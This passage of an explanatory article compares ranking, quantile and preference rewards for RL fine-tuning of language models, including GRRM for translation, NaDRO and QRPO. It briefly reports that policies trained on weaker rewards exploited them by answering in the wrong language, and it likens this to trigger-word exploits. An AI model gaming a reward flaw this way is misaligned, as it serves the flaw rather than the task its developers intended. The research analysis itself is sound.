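Models ranked translations much more accurately when they saw them together. Gemini's average accuracy rose from 56% to 70% on benchmarks with human judgements and a set of difficult idioms and slang. GRRM reached 64%, compared with 49% for a similar model that scored translations separately. Part of this difference comes from ties, because a tied score counts as an error unless the two translations are equally good.

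Yang and colleagues then used several rewards to train the same translation model with GRPO. A separate language model scored the results out of 100:

| Reward used in GRPO | Average ranking accuracy | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | – | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Language model, separate scores | 48.6% | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
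| Bradley-Terry reward model | 62.1% | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| GRRM | 64.4% | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

GRRM was the best reward in every column, but its ranking accuracy does not explain why. The Bradley-Terry model was only 2.3 percentage points less accurate on average, and it ranked English-to-Chinese translations more accurately than GRRM did (66.5% against 62.1%). Yet the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model was 11 points worse in that direction than the policy trained with GRRM.

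The cause was that the policies trained on the two other rewards often answered in English when the task called for another language, and those rewards did not penalise this enough. The ranking benchmarks consist largely of translations by existing systems, which seldom make this mistake. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of ranking error matters more than the number of errors, although they write that "any ranking inversion yields adversarial gradients". Randomly swapping two nearly equal translations in the ranking does little lasting harm, but repeatedly ranking answers in the wrong language too high gives the policy something to exploit, like the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments.

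They also point out that a relative judge may reward the best translation in a group even if all of them are bad. Scoring each translation on an absolute scale would not solve this within GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes information about the group's overall quality.

In *NaDRO*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025) use rankings because the labels are noisy. They train language models to make decisions in routing problems, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. A limited search produces the training data, so the option that looks best may not be the best. Their preference-based reward uses a ranking of the options instead of a single winner, which they present as a tradeoff between bias and variance.

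The three close replies from the earlier example illustrate such a trade-off. With a noise of 0.5, the replies worth 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 rank first about 42%, 33% and 25% of the time. If the top-ranked reply gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average rewards of the best and worst replies differ by 0.17, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 by rank, the average difference is still 0.17, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.41. However, the second-best reply then gets a reward of 0.5 even when the ranking is perfect, so training singles out the best reply less sharply.

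Qian and colleagues report that 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models trained with NaDRO significantly outperformed leading language models and standard fine-tuning. NaDRO also rewards the model for correctly assessing the state of the problem before it decides, so these results are only indirect evidence for the ranking reward.

### When reward sizes carry information

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) ranks each response against the starting model's responses to the same prompt instead of against the current group. The quantile reward, q, is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of them has a reward of 0.9, even if every other response in the training batch scores higher.

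QRPO trains the policy by regression instead of policy gradients. The expression for the best policy under a KL penalty normally contains an unknown constant for each prompt. With quantile rewards, the constant is the same for every prompt and has a simple formula, so QRPO can fit the probability of each response directly. At β = 0.1, the target makes a response with quantile reward q = 1 ten times as likely as it was at the start, and a response with q = 0.5 about a fifteenth as likely.

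Estimating q adds its own error. With n responses from the starting model, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n). For a median response, this is 0.50 with one comparison, 0.29 with three and 0.11 with twenty. Matrenok and colleagues found that more comparisons helped when the training responses came from the starting model. One to three were enough when the training responses came from a much stronger model, because most of those responses beat the starting model's. The experiments did not test the effect of mistakes in the rewards.

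The same study contains some evidence that turning rewards into preferences loses useful information. All the methods used ArmoRM, a reward model whose developers had trained it to resist length bias. DPO and SimPO used only the order of two responses, while REBEL used the difference between their rewards and QRPO used reward quantiles. Length was clearly associated with the reward implied by the policy in policies trained with DPO and SimPO, but not in those trained with REBEL and QRPO. Near-ties could explain this, because a preference label treats a longer response that scores slightly higher the same as one that scores much higher.

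On programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a solution passes, QRPO reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. The sizes of these rewards are meaningful, since passing nine tests out of ten is much better than passing one. But REBEL used them and still did worse than DPO, so using reward sizes does not guarantee a better policy.

GOPO's evenly spaced ranks make little sense for tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. Most responses in a group are tied, and ranking them in an arbitrary order would give equally correct answers different advantages. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly, but many of their differences may be smaller than the reward model's errors. A developer could treat such differences as ties and give the tied responses their average rank. With the rewards of 4.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, this would produce advantages of 2.00, −0.67, −0.67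 and −0.67, which is close to GRPO's result. Whether to spread the last three responses apart depends on how accurately the reward model can measure a difference of 0.1, which can't be determined from a single ranking.
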